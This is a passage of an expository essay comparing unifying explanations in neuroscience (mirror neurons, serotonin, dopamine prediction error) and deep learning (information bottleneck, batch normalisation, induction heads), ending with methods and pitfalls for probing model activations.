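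The "broken mirror" theory of autism failed most clearly. In 2005, Lindsay Oberman, Ramachandran and colleagues tested ten people with autism and reported the mu-wave pattern that Ramachandran had predicted. A year later, Mirella Dapretto and colleagues reported reduced activity in mirror-neuron areas when autistic children watched and imitated facial expressions. One section of *Mirror Neuron Forum* (Gallese, Gernsbacher and colleagues, 2011), a published debate between defenders and critics, points out that each of these prominent studies had twice failed to replicate and that the mu-wave study lacked a crucial control.

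Hobson and Bishop (2017), in *The interpretation of mu suppression as an index of mirror neuron activity*, also found that mu-wave research had largely failed to produce robust evidence about mirror neurons in language, social processes or autism. One difficulty is that the mu wave overlaps in frequency with the alpha rhythm, which changes with attention, so a child who is less interested in the video could produce a misleading result. Behaviour did not fit the theory either. Sowden, Koehne and colleagues, in *Intact Automatic Imitation and Typical Spatial Compatibility in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, gave 60 autistic adults a task that measures how much seeing a finger move helps or interferes with moving their own. They found that this automatic imitation was intact.

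Antonia Hamilton, a psychologist interviewed for The Transmitter's *'Broken mirror' concept of autism challenged*, said the theory assumes that the mirror system is responsible for understanding goals and for imitation, that autistic people are impaired in both, and that these impairments cause their social difficulties. Evidence for all of these assumptions was weak. Advocates replied that the mirror system itself could be normal in autism and that the fault lay elsewhere. In *Continuing to look in the mirror*, Yates and Hobson (2020) found insufficient support for the original theory but some for a model that combines two of its successors, in which the problem may lie in how other brain systems control the mirror system. That model may turn out to be right, but it is a different hypothesis, so the original theory's apparent successes don't count as evidence for it.

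### Training the mirror system to run backwards

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed that the match between seeing and doing in mirror neurons is learned. If natural selection had instead shaped these neurons for understanding others, the match would be their essential feature. On Heyes's associative account, a baby starts with some neurons that respond to the sight of actions and others that control movement. Whenever the baby sees and does the same thing at about the same time, for instance by watching its own hand or being imitated by a parent, the connections between the corresponding neurons grow stronger. The same kind of learning made Pavlov's dogs salivate at a signal for food.

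The account made a risky prediction that people who repeatedly saw one action while doing another would acquire a mirror system that matches seen actions to the wrong movements. Catmur, Walsh and Heyes tested this with finger movements in *Sensorimotor Learning Configures the Human Mirror System* (2007). They applied a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex while people watched a hand, and measured the resulting twitch in a muscle that moves the index finger and one that moves the little finger. Before training, watching an index finger move enlarged the twitch in the index-finger muscle, and watching a little finger move enlarged the twitch in the little-finger muscle.

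One group then practised moving the index finger whenever the little finger on the screen moved, and vice versa, for 864 trials. A second group copied the movement they saw. Twenty-four hours later, the effect was unchanged in the second group but had reversed in the first: seeing the index finger move now enlarged the twitch in the little-finger muscle. Both groups had seen and performed each movement equally often, so the reversal must have come from the pairing of what they saw with what they did.

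Catmur and colleagues tested only 16 people, eight in each group, chosen from 44 because they showed the clearest initial effect. Other experiments support the result, however. *Tinbergen on mirror neurons* (Heyes, 2014) cites studies in which brief training enhanced, abolished, reversed or created mirror responses, including responses to arbitrary geometric shapes. The associative account also explains why some monkey mirror neurons respond to the sound of tearing paper, which evolution could hardly have prepared them for. These experiments cannot establish how the system first develops, because adults could relearn a connection even if they were born with it.

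*Learning to understand others' actions* (Press, Heyes and Kilner, 2010) argues that mirror neurons could help people interpret actions even if they arise through associative learning. But a learned origin removes one reason to expect a single purpose behind all the findings. If the same learning process produces mirror and counter-mirror responses depending on experience, researchers have to demonstrate each function separately.

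### What the defenders reply

Bonini and colleagues, who work at Parma with Gallese, accept that there is no conclusive evidence for the broken-mirror theory. They agree with the critics that mirror-neuron regions take part in perceiving actions, discriminating speech and imitating, but disagree with them on other points.

In one experiment, stimulating a parietal region made people worse at judging a person's intention from the details of their hand movement. Critics had argued that movement cannot reveal intention, because a person can grasp a cup in the same way to drink from it or to put it away. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports newer evidence that the movements differ slightly and that observers could use the difference. Keysers, Paracampo and Gazzola (2018), in *What neuromodulation and lesion studies tell us*, also interpret the stimulation and patient studies more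 favourably than Heyes and Catmur do. They say that disrupting the network impairs the processing of goals as well as movements. The negative conclusion about high-level understanding is therefore less secure than the one about autism.

Bonini and colleagues discuss the origins of mirror neurons, citing monkeys with a particular genetic variant. These monkeys lack certain neurons that respond to others' actions, but their associative learning is unimpaired. This suggests that genes lay down a structure that experience then adjusts. Bonini and colleagues consider the question of origins open and doubt that any experiment will settle it.

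They also defend a broader idea, the "mirror mechanism", by which the brain maps information about others onto circuits that mainly serve the self. Some of the evidence is causal. For example, cells in a rat's anterior cingulate cortex respond when another rat is in pain, and when researchers silence the region, the rat freezes less when it sees another rat get a shock. This is better evidence for something like empathy than Ramachandran had in 2000, but it comes from a different part of the brain and supports a looser claim than the original.

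The definition has loosened in the same way. Researchers now count cells that respond to objects, tools or moving shapes as mirror neurons, and Bonini and colleagues acknowledge that large-scale recordings would have found far fewer under the original criteria. They regard this as normal progress from a first description to a fuller one. Hickok told Nautilus that the concept had become an "untestable theory". Both views are partly right. The recordings have held up in many laboratories, but "mirror mechanism" now covers cells that do quite different things, so the findings attributed to it do not necessarily share a cause.

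### The serotonin theory of depression

Serotonin is one of the chemicals that neurons use to signal to each other. In the 1950s, doctors noticed that iproniazid, a tuberculosis drug, improved some patients' mood, and researchers found that it slows the breakdown of serotonin and related chemicals. Imipramine, an early antidepressant, keeps the same chemicals active for longer. Reserpine, a treatment for high blood pressure, depletes them, and doctors reported that some patients who took it became depressed. The psychiatrist Alec Coppen argued in *The Biochemistry of Affective Disorders* (1967) that a shortage of serotonin might be an important part of the explanation for depression.

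A shortage of serotonin would explain why two kinds of drug relieved depression and a third seemed to cause it. Later findings appeared to fit. In 1976 Marie Åsberg and colleagues reported that depressed patients with low levels of a serotonin breakdown product in their spinal fluid were more likely to attempt suicide. Fluoxetine (Prozac) and similar drugs, which act mainly on serotonin, became widely used from the late 1980s. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in people with one version of a serotonin-related gene.

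Some awkward evidence was available from the start. *Reserpine in the Treatment of Anxious and Depressed Patients* (Davies and Shepherd, 1955) reported a placebo-controlled trial in which reserpine seemed to help.

In *The Serotonin Theory of Depression*, Moncrieff and colleagues (2022) covered the main lines of research in an umbrella review, a review of existing reviews and other large analyses. They found no consistent link between depression and levels of serotonin or its breakdown product in body fluids. Brain scans of serotonin receptors and of the protein that removes serotonin from the gaps between neurons gave weak and inconsistent results. Some results suggested that depressed people had more serotonin available, though earlier antidepressant use might explain this. In the genetic studies, which included one of about 115,000 people and another of about 43,000, neither the gene for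 this protein alone nor its combination with stress predicted depression.

The review also covered experiments that temporarily lower serotonin by depriving people of tryptophan, which the body uses to make serotonin. This did not lower mood in most healthy volunteers. The review found weak evidence of an effect in people with a family history of depression, from a combined sample of only 75.

Jauhar and 34 colleagues replied in *A Leaky Umbrella Has Little Value* (2023). They criticised the review's methods and its interpretation of several studies, and emphasised tryptophan experiments in people who had recovered from depression, some of whom relapse briefly when their serotonin falls. Moncrieff and colleagues answered in *The Serotonin Hypothesis of Depression* (2023), asking in the subtitle whether the hypothesis can be "both long discarded and still supported". The question was fair,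 because some critics had dismissed the review for attacking a theory that no expert still held, while others maintained that serotonin was clearly involved.

The two responses are compatible if they concern different claims. Low serotonin might tip a vulnerable person into depression without being the usual cause. *Brain Serotonin Release Is Reduced in Patients With Depression* (Erritzoe and colleagues, 2023) offers some support for a narrower theory. The researchers gave amphetamine, which makes neurons release serotonin, to 17 people with depression and 20 healthy people, and used brain scans to estimate how much serotonin they released. The depressed group released less on average. But the sample was small, some of the patients also had Parkinson's disease, and the two groups' results overlapped. We can reasonably conclude that serotonin is involved in some cases of depression and that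 the simple deficit theory is wrong.

Antidepressants work to some extent, but that does not show that a serotonin deficit causes depression. Cipriani and colleagues (2018) compared 21 antidepressants using data from 522 trials and found that all of them outperformed placebo, with a modest average benefit. Lacasse and Leo (2005), in *Serotonin and Depression*, give the example of aspirin, which relieves headaches although nobody thinks that a lack of aspirin causes them. A treatment can compensate for a problem somewhere else, or dull the symptoms whatever their cause. The timing is also difficult for the deficit theory to explain, since these drugs begin to affect serotonin within hours but patients usually take weeks to feel much better. To test the theory directly, researchers have to find out whether people who become depressed had low serotonin beforehand, and whether lowering serotonin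 makes other people depressed.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

Recordings that Wolfram Schultz and colleagues made in monkeys from the 1980s onwards did not fit well with the popular view of dopamine as the brain's pleasure chemical. Dopamine neurons fired when a drop of juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkey had learned that a light or sound predicted the juice, the neurons fired at the signal and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped at the time it was due.

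Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, explained all three patterns with one equation:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward received at time *t*, V(t) is the future reward the animal expected up to that point, and V(t+1) is what it expects from then on. The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. δ is the reward prediction error, which is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed this learning method in the 1980s for machines and as a model of animal conditioning, so they did not design it to fit dopamine recordings.

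Researchers can also use the equation to calculate how large the responses should be. Suppose that a drop of juice is worth 1, a light is followed by juice three times in four, and γ is close enough to 1 to ignore. When the light comes on, expected reward rises from 0 to 0.75, so the error is +0.75. If the juice arrives, the error is 1 − 0.75, or +0.25. If it doesn't, the error is −0.75. A researcher can therefore work out what the response to the juice should be from the response to the light, just as one of Copernicus's numbers for Mars could be calculated from the other.

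Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz (2003), in *Discrete Coding of Reward Probability and Uncertainty by Dopamine Neurons*, trained monkeys to associate signals with five different probabilities of receiving juice. As the probability rose, the neurons responded more to the signal and less to the juice. Bayer and Glimcher (2005), in *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal*, found that firing tracked the difference between the latest reward and a weighted average of earlier ones. This relationship held when outcomes were better than expected but not when they were worse, perhaps because the neurons fire so slowly at rest that their firing rate can't fall much further.

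A subtler test used an effect called blocking. If an animal already knows that a sound predicts juice, and researchers then add a light to the sound, the animal learns little about the light because it already expects the juice. Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001), in *Dopamine Responses Comply with Basic Assumptions of Formal Learning Theory*, showed that dopamine neurons also respond little to such a light, although it has accompanied juice many times. If the neurons responded to whatever had accompanied a reward, the light should produce a strong response.

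This evidence was about what dopamine neurons do, and it left open whether their firing causes learning. Steinberg and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, used rats whose dopamine neurons they could switch on with light. In a blocking experiment, they briefly activated the neurons when the expected reward arrived. This created an artificial prediction error, and the rats learned about the added signal, which they would otherwise have ignored. Activating the neurons at other times did not have this effect.

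The artificial dopamine in this experiment might simply have acted as an extra reward. Maes and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Evidence Supporting the Proposal That Dopamine Transients Function as Temporal Difference Prediction Errors*, tested whether the dopamine burst at a learned signal represents the animal's prediction or a prediction error. If it represents the prediction, suppressing it should interfere with blocking, which depends on that prediction. If it is an error, suppressing it should instead stop the animal from learning about a new cue that comes before the signal. Suppressing the burst in rats stopped this learning and did not interfere with blocking.

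The theory still has serious opponents. Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Release Conveys Causal Associations*, proposed that animals learn mainly by looking back from a reward to what came before it. On this account, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning, and only sometimes resembles a prediction error. In one test, they gave mice sugar water at random times. A standard prediction-error model implies that the dopamine response should stay level or shrink as the mice get used to the situation, but it grew. Burke and colleagues (2023), from the same laboratory, reported that mice needed about a tenth as many rewards to learn when the rewards came ten times further apart. A standard prediction-error model does not predict this either.

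Supporters of prediction error have responded with their own experiments. Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Contingency Explains Behavior and Dopamine Signals During Associative Learning*, taught mice that an odour predicted water and then gave them extra water between trials. The dopamine response to the odour fell when the extra water came without warning, but fell much less when a different odour came before it. A prediction-error model reproduced this result once it treated the waiting period as a situation with its own value, while Jeong's look-back model did not reproduce it.

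This reply makes the theory harder to refute, because the equation needs a list of the situations that the animal distinguishes, and a researcher who can revise that list after seeing the data can fit many different results. The original theory had already required a similar adjustment. Simple versions predicted a dip at the usual time when juice came early, but Hollerman and Schultz found in 1998 that there was none. The dispute remains open, but both sides can simulate their models and calculate what dopamine should do in a new experiment, so their predictions can be tested.

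### What set the three apart beforehand

The dopamine theory had hardly any causal evidence in 1997, and Steinberg's experiment came 16 years later, so causal evidence did not set it apart from the beginning. The serotonin theory had more causal evidence at the start, since it began with drugs that changed people's moods. But the drugs' effects were evidence about whether raising serotonin helps, and the theory was that a lack of serotonin causes the illness.

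The three proposals also differed in other ways that a careful reader could have seen at the time. The dopamine proposal was about what one group of neurons signals, and researchers could record those neurons directly. It predicted the direction and relative size of the response in untested situations, and it contradicted the existing view that dopamine represents pleasure. Ramachandran's framework covered far more of human life, relied on a term that could mean three different abilities, and had to be tested in people through signals that attention could also change. The serotonin theory did not specify how low serotonin had to be, in which part of the brain, or in what proportion of patients, so when one type of study found no shortage, researchers could still look for it in another.

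A definite prediction was no guarantee of success either. Ramachandran's forecast about the mu wave was specific, and the first published study confirmed it. It took independent groups repeating the experiment to show that the result was unreliable. (Whether a successful forecast should count for more than an equally good fit to old findings is a separate question.)

We cannot estimate from these three cases how often unifying explanations fail, because we chose them for their fame and for what later research revealed about them. A different choice could have produced three failures or three successes. The cases also differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. To estimate a failure rate, a historian would have to list every unifying proposal published in a field over some period, regardless of its later reputation, and follow up each one.

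## Unifying explanations in deep learning that failed or narrowed

Researchers who study artificial networks can change one part of a network, retrain it and see what happens, whereas neuroscientists waited years for tools that could switch on dopamine neurons at a chosen moment. Deep learning researchers have used such experiments to test popular explanations of why networks cope with unfamiliar data, why batch normalisation speeds up training, and how language models learn from examples in a prompt.

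### The information bottleneck

A large network has enough weights to memorise its training examples, yet it usually generalises to examples it has not seen. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) proposed that a network first fits the training examples and then discards most of the information about them that it doesn't need.

The proposal applied an older theory by Tishby and others, the information bottleneck, about how to summarise data for a particular purpose. The theory uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. The 2017 experiments used 4,096 equally likely inputs, so identifying one takes 12 bits. If a layer's activations narrow the possibilities to 64 equally likely inputs, it would take six more bits to find the right one, so the layer carries six bits about the input. With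 X for the input, Y for the correct label and T for the layer, the best summary minimises

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

where β sets how many bits about the input a bit about the label is worth.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked both quantities during training and saw two phases. The layers quickly gained information about the label, then spent most of the training time losing information about the input, which the two researchers called compression. They attributed compression to stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. Once the network makes few errors, random differences between batches dominate the adjustments and the weights wander. They argued that this wandering erases irrelevant detail, and believed that the process was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting". They also used it to explain why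 extra layers shorten training, and concluded that there is practically no point in interpreting a single neuron.

The evidence came from small networks with up to seven hidden layers of at most 12 units each. Fifty networks with different starting weights followed similar paths. Each unit used the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The researchers estimated mutual information by sorting the outputs into 30 equal bins. They could not make the same measurements in large networks, but were convinced that the findings were general.

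In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) reran the original code and found the same two phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, a function that engineers often prefer, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The ReLU networks also generalised well, but their information about the input rose throughout training. Larger networks trained to recognise handwritten digits showed the same contrast between tanh and ReLU under a different estimator.

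The bins explain most of the difference between tanh and ReLU networks. As training enlarges the weights, the outputs of tanh units move toward −1 or 1. Outputs of 0.94 and 0.99 fall into the same bin, so the measure treats them as identical, although the difference can still affect the next layer. When nearly all of a unit's outputs are in the two end bins, the measured information about the input drops to about one bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so large outputs do not pile up in this way. A more basic problem, which Saxe and colleagues also pointed out, is that the true mutual information between a continuous input and a layer is generally infinite in a network without randomness. Any finite figure depends on bins or noise that researchers add for the measurement and that are not part of the network.

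Saxe and colleagues then tested whether compression was linked to generalisation. In networks with purely linear units, they could calculate the information exactly for a given amount of added noise. Some of these networks generalised well and others overfitted, but none compressed. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed but still overfitted. To test whether the randomness of small batches causes compression, they removed it by training networks on the whole dataset at every step. The tanh networks compressed as before.

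Part of the original intuition held up. When 70 of a network's 100 inputs contained only noise, the network lost information about those 70. But it did so while fitting the useful inputs, and its total information about the input kept rising.

Shwartz-Ziv (spelled "Schwartz-Ziv" in the 2017 paper) answered the criticism in a 2022 doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. Saxe and colleagues had set their ReLU bins by the largest output of any layer at any time in training. Shwartz-Ziv argued that this mixes unrelated changes, because outputs vary greatly between layers and over time. The thesis also listed several groups that had found compression in ReLU networks using other estimators. One of them, led by Ziv Goldfeld, traced the compression to the network clustering together inputs of the same class.

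Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, give each side some support. Using estimators that adapt to a network's activity, they found compression even in networks without saturating activation functions such as tanh. But the amount varied a lot with the starting weights, and only compression in the last layer correlated with better generalisation.

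So the reply better supports the claim that compression happens than the claim that it makes networks generalise. The complaint about bins doesn't apply to the linear networks, which Saxe and colleagues analysed without bins, although Shwartz-Ziv dismissed those networks as a toy example. The thesis also cites a mathematical bound in which each bit of compression has the same effect as doubling the training data. But such a bound only limits how badly a compressed network can do, so an uncompressed network may still do well.

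*To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of a neighbouring field, describes the results on compression as inconsistent. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) accepts that ReLU networks generalised without a compression phase, and reports compression with five activation functions under a redefined measure. The new measure may be better, but as with the looser definition of mirror neurons, its successes are not evidence for the original claim.

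### Why batch normalisation works

In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation, which makes networks train faster and more reliably. For each unit in a layer, it takes the values *x* that the unit produces across a batch of examples, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ. The network then rescales and shifts the result by two learned numbers, *a* and *b*:

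y = a(x − μ)/σ + b

Ioffe and Szegedy wanted to reduce what they called internal covariate shift. Whenever training adjusts an early layer, it changes the distribution of inputs that later layers have to learn from. Holding the mean and variance of those inputs steady should make learning easier.

By 2018 most deep learning models used batch normalization by default, and most researchers accepted the original explanation for why it worked. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) noted that there was little concrete evidence for this explanation. The technique's success did not show why it worked, just as the success of antidepressants does not show that a serotonin deficit causes depression.

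In their main test, they trained image classifiers with batch normalisation and added random noise straight after each normalisation step to make the layers' inputs unstable again. The noise had a mean other than zero and a variance other than one, and both changed at every training step. Layers in these networks received less stable inputs than layers in networks without batch normalisation. The noisy networks still trained almost as well as those with normal batch normalisation and much better than those without it. If the technique worked because it stabilised inputs, the noise should have removed most of the benefit.

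The same amount of noise prevented a network without batch normalisation from training at all, so unstable inputs can do harm. The experiment shows only that batch normalisation keeps its advantage when the inputs are unstable.

Because the mean and variance may be a poor measure of covariate shift, Santurkar and colleagues also tried a broader one. In training, a layer's gradient is used to change its weights in a way that reduces the error. They calculated each layer's gradient before and after updating all the layers below it, and treated the difference as the shift. Networks with batch normalisation had as much of this shift as ordinary networks, and often more. A 25-layer linear network had almost no shift without batch normalisation. With it, the gradients before and after the update were nearly uncorrelated, yet the network trained much better.

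Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation smooths the loss landscape, the surface formed by the network's error as its weights vary. On a smooth surface, the gradient still points in a useful direction after a large step, so training can go faster. They found that gradients were far more predictable with batch normalisation, by a factor of nearly 100 early in training, and proved that it improves smoothness under certain conditions. Other normalisation methods, which do not stabilise the distributions, had similar effects on smoothness and training.

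This explanation has evidence that the old one lacked, but smoothness and fast training could still share another cause. A test as direct as the noise experiment would keep batch normalisation but make the landscape rough again. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook-style survey, analyses the technique through its smoothing effect. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes another proposal, that batch normalisation makes some very deep networks behave like shallower ones early in training. Researchers have largely discredited the original explanation, but its replacement is less settled.

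### Induction heads

In-context learning is a language model's ability to use earlier text in its prompt without any change to its weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) presented evidence that induction heads, the components that continue repeated patterns such as "ABABA", might be responsible for most in-context learning.

Attention heads let a model bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that adds to each token information about the token before it. The induction head uses this information to find what followed the current token last time. Olsson and colleagues illustrated the effect of induction heads with the opening of the first Harry Potter book. After these heads form, a model gets better at completing "Dursley" once the name has appeared, but worse at predicting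 the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by whether they continue repeated strings of random tokens. They also claimed that these heads match text that is merely similar, and so account for in-context learning in general. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This difference grew abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 on a logarithmic scale, where 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability about 1.5 times higher at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same short period. In models with only one layer, which cannot contain the necessary pair of heads, the difference never grew much.

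The researchers also ran interventions. When they altered the architecture so that a single layer could match a token's predecessor, one-layer models acquired in-context learning and deeper models acquired it earlier. When they ablated induction heads in small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. Ordinary language models also contain MLPs, layers that process each token separately, which make ablations of heads harder to interpret. Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on the full-scale models. They rated their strongest evidence as follows.

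| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For the largest models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" relied on examples as well as on evidence that induction heads formed at about the same time as in-context learning improved. A few heads in a model with 13 billion parameters copied random strings and also performed more abstract tasks, such as translating between English, French and German. These examples show that induction heads can do more than copy, but not how much of the model's in-context learning they perform.

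Olsson and colleagues warned that a hidden common cause might explain why induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time. At that point in training, a model may learn to combine heads from different layers, which would allow induction heads to form together with other mechanisms that also use the context. Later summaries did not always repeat this warning. The 2024 survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* reports that researchers assume induction heads are critical because they appear together with in-context learning, though it adds that the theory needs more ablation studies.

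### A rival mechanism: function-vector heads

In few-shot learning, the best-known form of in-context learning, a prompt gives several examples of a task and the model completes a new one. After "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:", it should answer "dry". Two groups, led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel, found that some attention heads produce a compact summary of the task, called a function vector. Adding the vector for opposites to the model's activations tends to make it give opposites, even when the prompt has no useful examples.

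To find function-vector heads, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task. They then patch in a head's average output from intact prompts and measure how much this raises the score of the correct answer.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. They used 45 tasks, 26 to find function-vector heads and 19 to test the effect of ablating heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function vectors. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. But the two properties were correlated, since heads in the top 2% for one typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for the other.

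This correlation had misled earlier studies. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the strongest induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell, as others had found. They then repeated the test but spared the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered it a lot. The two kinds of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

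The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for improving few-shot answers but selected induction heads by where they attend in random text. Testing on separate tasks prevents simple overfitting but does not remove this difference. Ablation can also understate a head's importance if other components compensate for its removal. Neither problem easily explains why the gap between the two kinds of head widens as models grow.

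The older claim also used a different measure. Olsson and colleagues had openly chosen to measure how much better models predict the 500th token than the 50th, rather than few-shot learning. When Yin and Steinhardt used this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in the larger models, though the gap shrank with size. The term "in-context learning" covers both abilities, and it caused the same confusion as "action understanding" did in mirror neuron research. The claim has narrowed, but induction heads are still a real mechanism that helps models predict text.

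The training history of the Pythia models suggests a closer relationship between the two mechanisms. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads and gradually stopped behaving like them. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction.

One hypothesis is that induction is a stepping stone to the more effective mechanism. Consistent with this, few-shot accuracy starts to improve when induction heads appear and continues to rise afterwards. But some function-vector heads never behaved like induction heads. The alternative is that function-vector heads combine induction with something else. If so, those with little induction should matter less, but the ablations showed that they matter a great deal. Removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector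 heads still develop could test the first hypothesis.

### Hierarchical data as a common cause

Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, try to explain both kinds of head together with the Hydra effect, in which other parts of a model compensate when researchers ablate one part. They propose a common cause in the training data. A document has an overall topic, the topic influences what each passage is about, and both influence the words. They call this hierarchical latent structure, "latent" because the model sees only the words.

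To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the topic from several separate passages. If the passages are independent once the topic is known, each adds its own term to the evidence:

log p(topic | text) = log p(topic) + e₁ + e₂ + … − log p(text)

Here *e₁* is the log probability of the first passage given the topic, and so on. Rohweder and colleagues connect gathering this evidence with induction heads, and the resulting estimate of the topic with function vectors. To explain the Hydra effect, they need two further assumptions. Learning from one passage must interfere little with learning from another, so that different parts of the model specialise. Estimates of the same topic must have diminishing returns, so that losing one does little harm.

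The mathematics is looser than the word "unify" suggests. The first theorem implies that the model must combine evidence from different places, but not that it will do so by finding a repeated token and copying what came next. The proof about the Hydra effect comes close to assuming its conclusion, because it assumes that the removed part contributes roughly nothing on average once the rest of the model's activity is known.

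The experiments are more useful because they vary the supposed cause. Rohweder and colleagues trained ten pairs of small models on artificial sequences. In one version of the data, a hidden topic linked the 16 segments of each sequence, while the "flat" version had similar surface statistics but no topic. Induction heads, function vectors and compensation between heads (the Hydra effect) were all much stronger in models trained with the topic. The flat models also met the two extra assumptions but showed no Hydra effect. When the researchers ablated whole layers instead of single heads, the difference in compensation was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

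They next trained models with 17 million parameters on two artificial languages. All three phenomena appeared in models trained on the language with nested grammatical rules, but none appeared when each word depended only on a fixed number of preceding words. For comparison with real text, they used OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and found induction heads and compensation between layers. They did not measure its function vectors, to save computing time, so they never observed all three phenomena together in a model trained on natural language.

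The flat data are also a weak control for function vectors. In the small models, the researchers measured function vectors by taking activity from the earlier segments and testing whether it helped predict a word in the last one. The flat data have no topic, so the earlier segments contain no information about that word, and a score near zero was almost inevitable. Any theory on which models use context when it helps would predict the same result. The induction test is fairer because it used separate random strings, but learning to look back beyond the current segment still would not have helped the flat models during training.

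Several possible results would refute Rohweder and colleagues' account, although they do not list any. They present the three phenomena as guaranteed under their assumptions, so a trained model that meets the assumptions but lacks one of the three would count against their account. If hierarchy is the common cause, gradually weakening the influence of the topic should weaken all three. If induction heads stayed strong while function vectors disappeared, the two would need at least partly separate explanations.

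They also claim that hierarchy is necessary. To test this, researchers could train a model on random strings that each occur twice, with no topics or passages. Copying would help such a model, and if it developed induction heads, hierarchy would not be necessary for them. A defender might call the repeated string a kind of hidden structure. But if any repetition counts as hierarchy, the account claims little more than that models learn to use earlier text when it helps.

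## Evidence from reading a model's internal activity

The evidence in the deference paper, like that for most one-mechanism claims, begins with readings of the model's activations. The group records them while a user disputes an answer, claims to have written an essay or sounds sure of something, and finds one direction active every time, without changing anything inside the model at this stage. The readings suggest that the activations carry some information common to the three situations, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

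One is that the model does not use the direction in the way its label implies. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) estimates how often this happens with sparse autoencoder features. The researchers labelled each feature with the word that most disproportionately came next when the feature was active, and kept the features with the strongest associations, from four layers of two small Pythia models. They then ablated each feature to see whether the model became worse at predicting that word in particular. It did for 45% of the features, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar levels of activity. A strong association is therefore informative, but more than half of these features failed the test, some perhaps only because it was not sensitive enough.

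The label may also be too broad or wrong. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, and training data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. If a neuron makes the Spanish masculine, "doctor" and "male" describe it equally well on those data. The first label implies that the model infers gender from profession, whereas under the second the model may not be biased. Only sentences in which the two labels don't coincide, such as one about a male nurse, can show which is right.

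Finally, the inputs may share a property unrelated to the claimed mechanism. "I think you're wrong", "I wrote this" and "I'm sure" all contain the word "I". A direction that tracked first-person language would be active in all three situations, but also when a user asks an unrelated question such as "Where can I buy stamps?"

### Control tasks for probes

A probe learns from examples, so it may succeed by memorising them even when the model's activations contain little of interest. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it for every occurrence, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn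 them only by memorising each word's label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one can memorise nearly anything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because that layer makes each word's identity easier to read.

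One weakness of selectivity as a measure is that a low value can reflect the model as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a different kind of probe that scored 74.48% on a control task. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes this to the control task's assumption that activations can't help with random labels. Activations that clearly identify each word do help, because they leave the probe with less to do.

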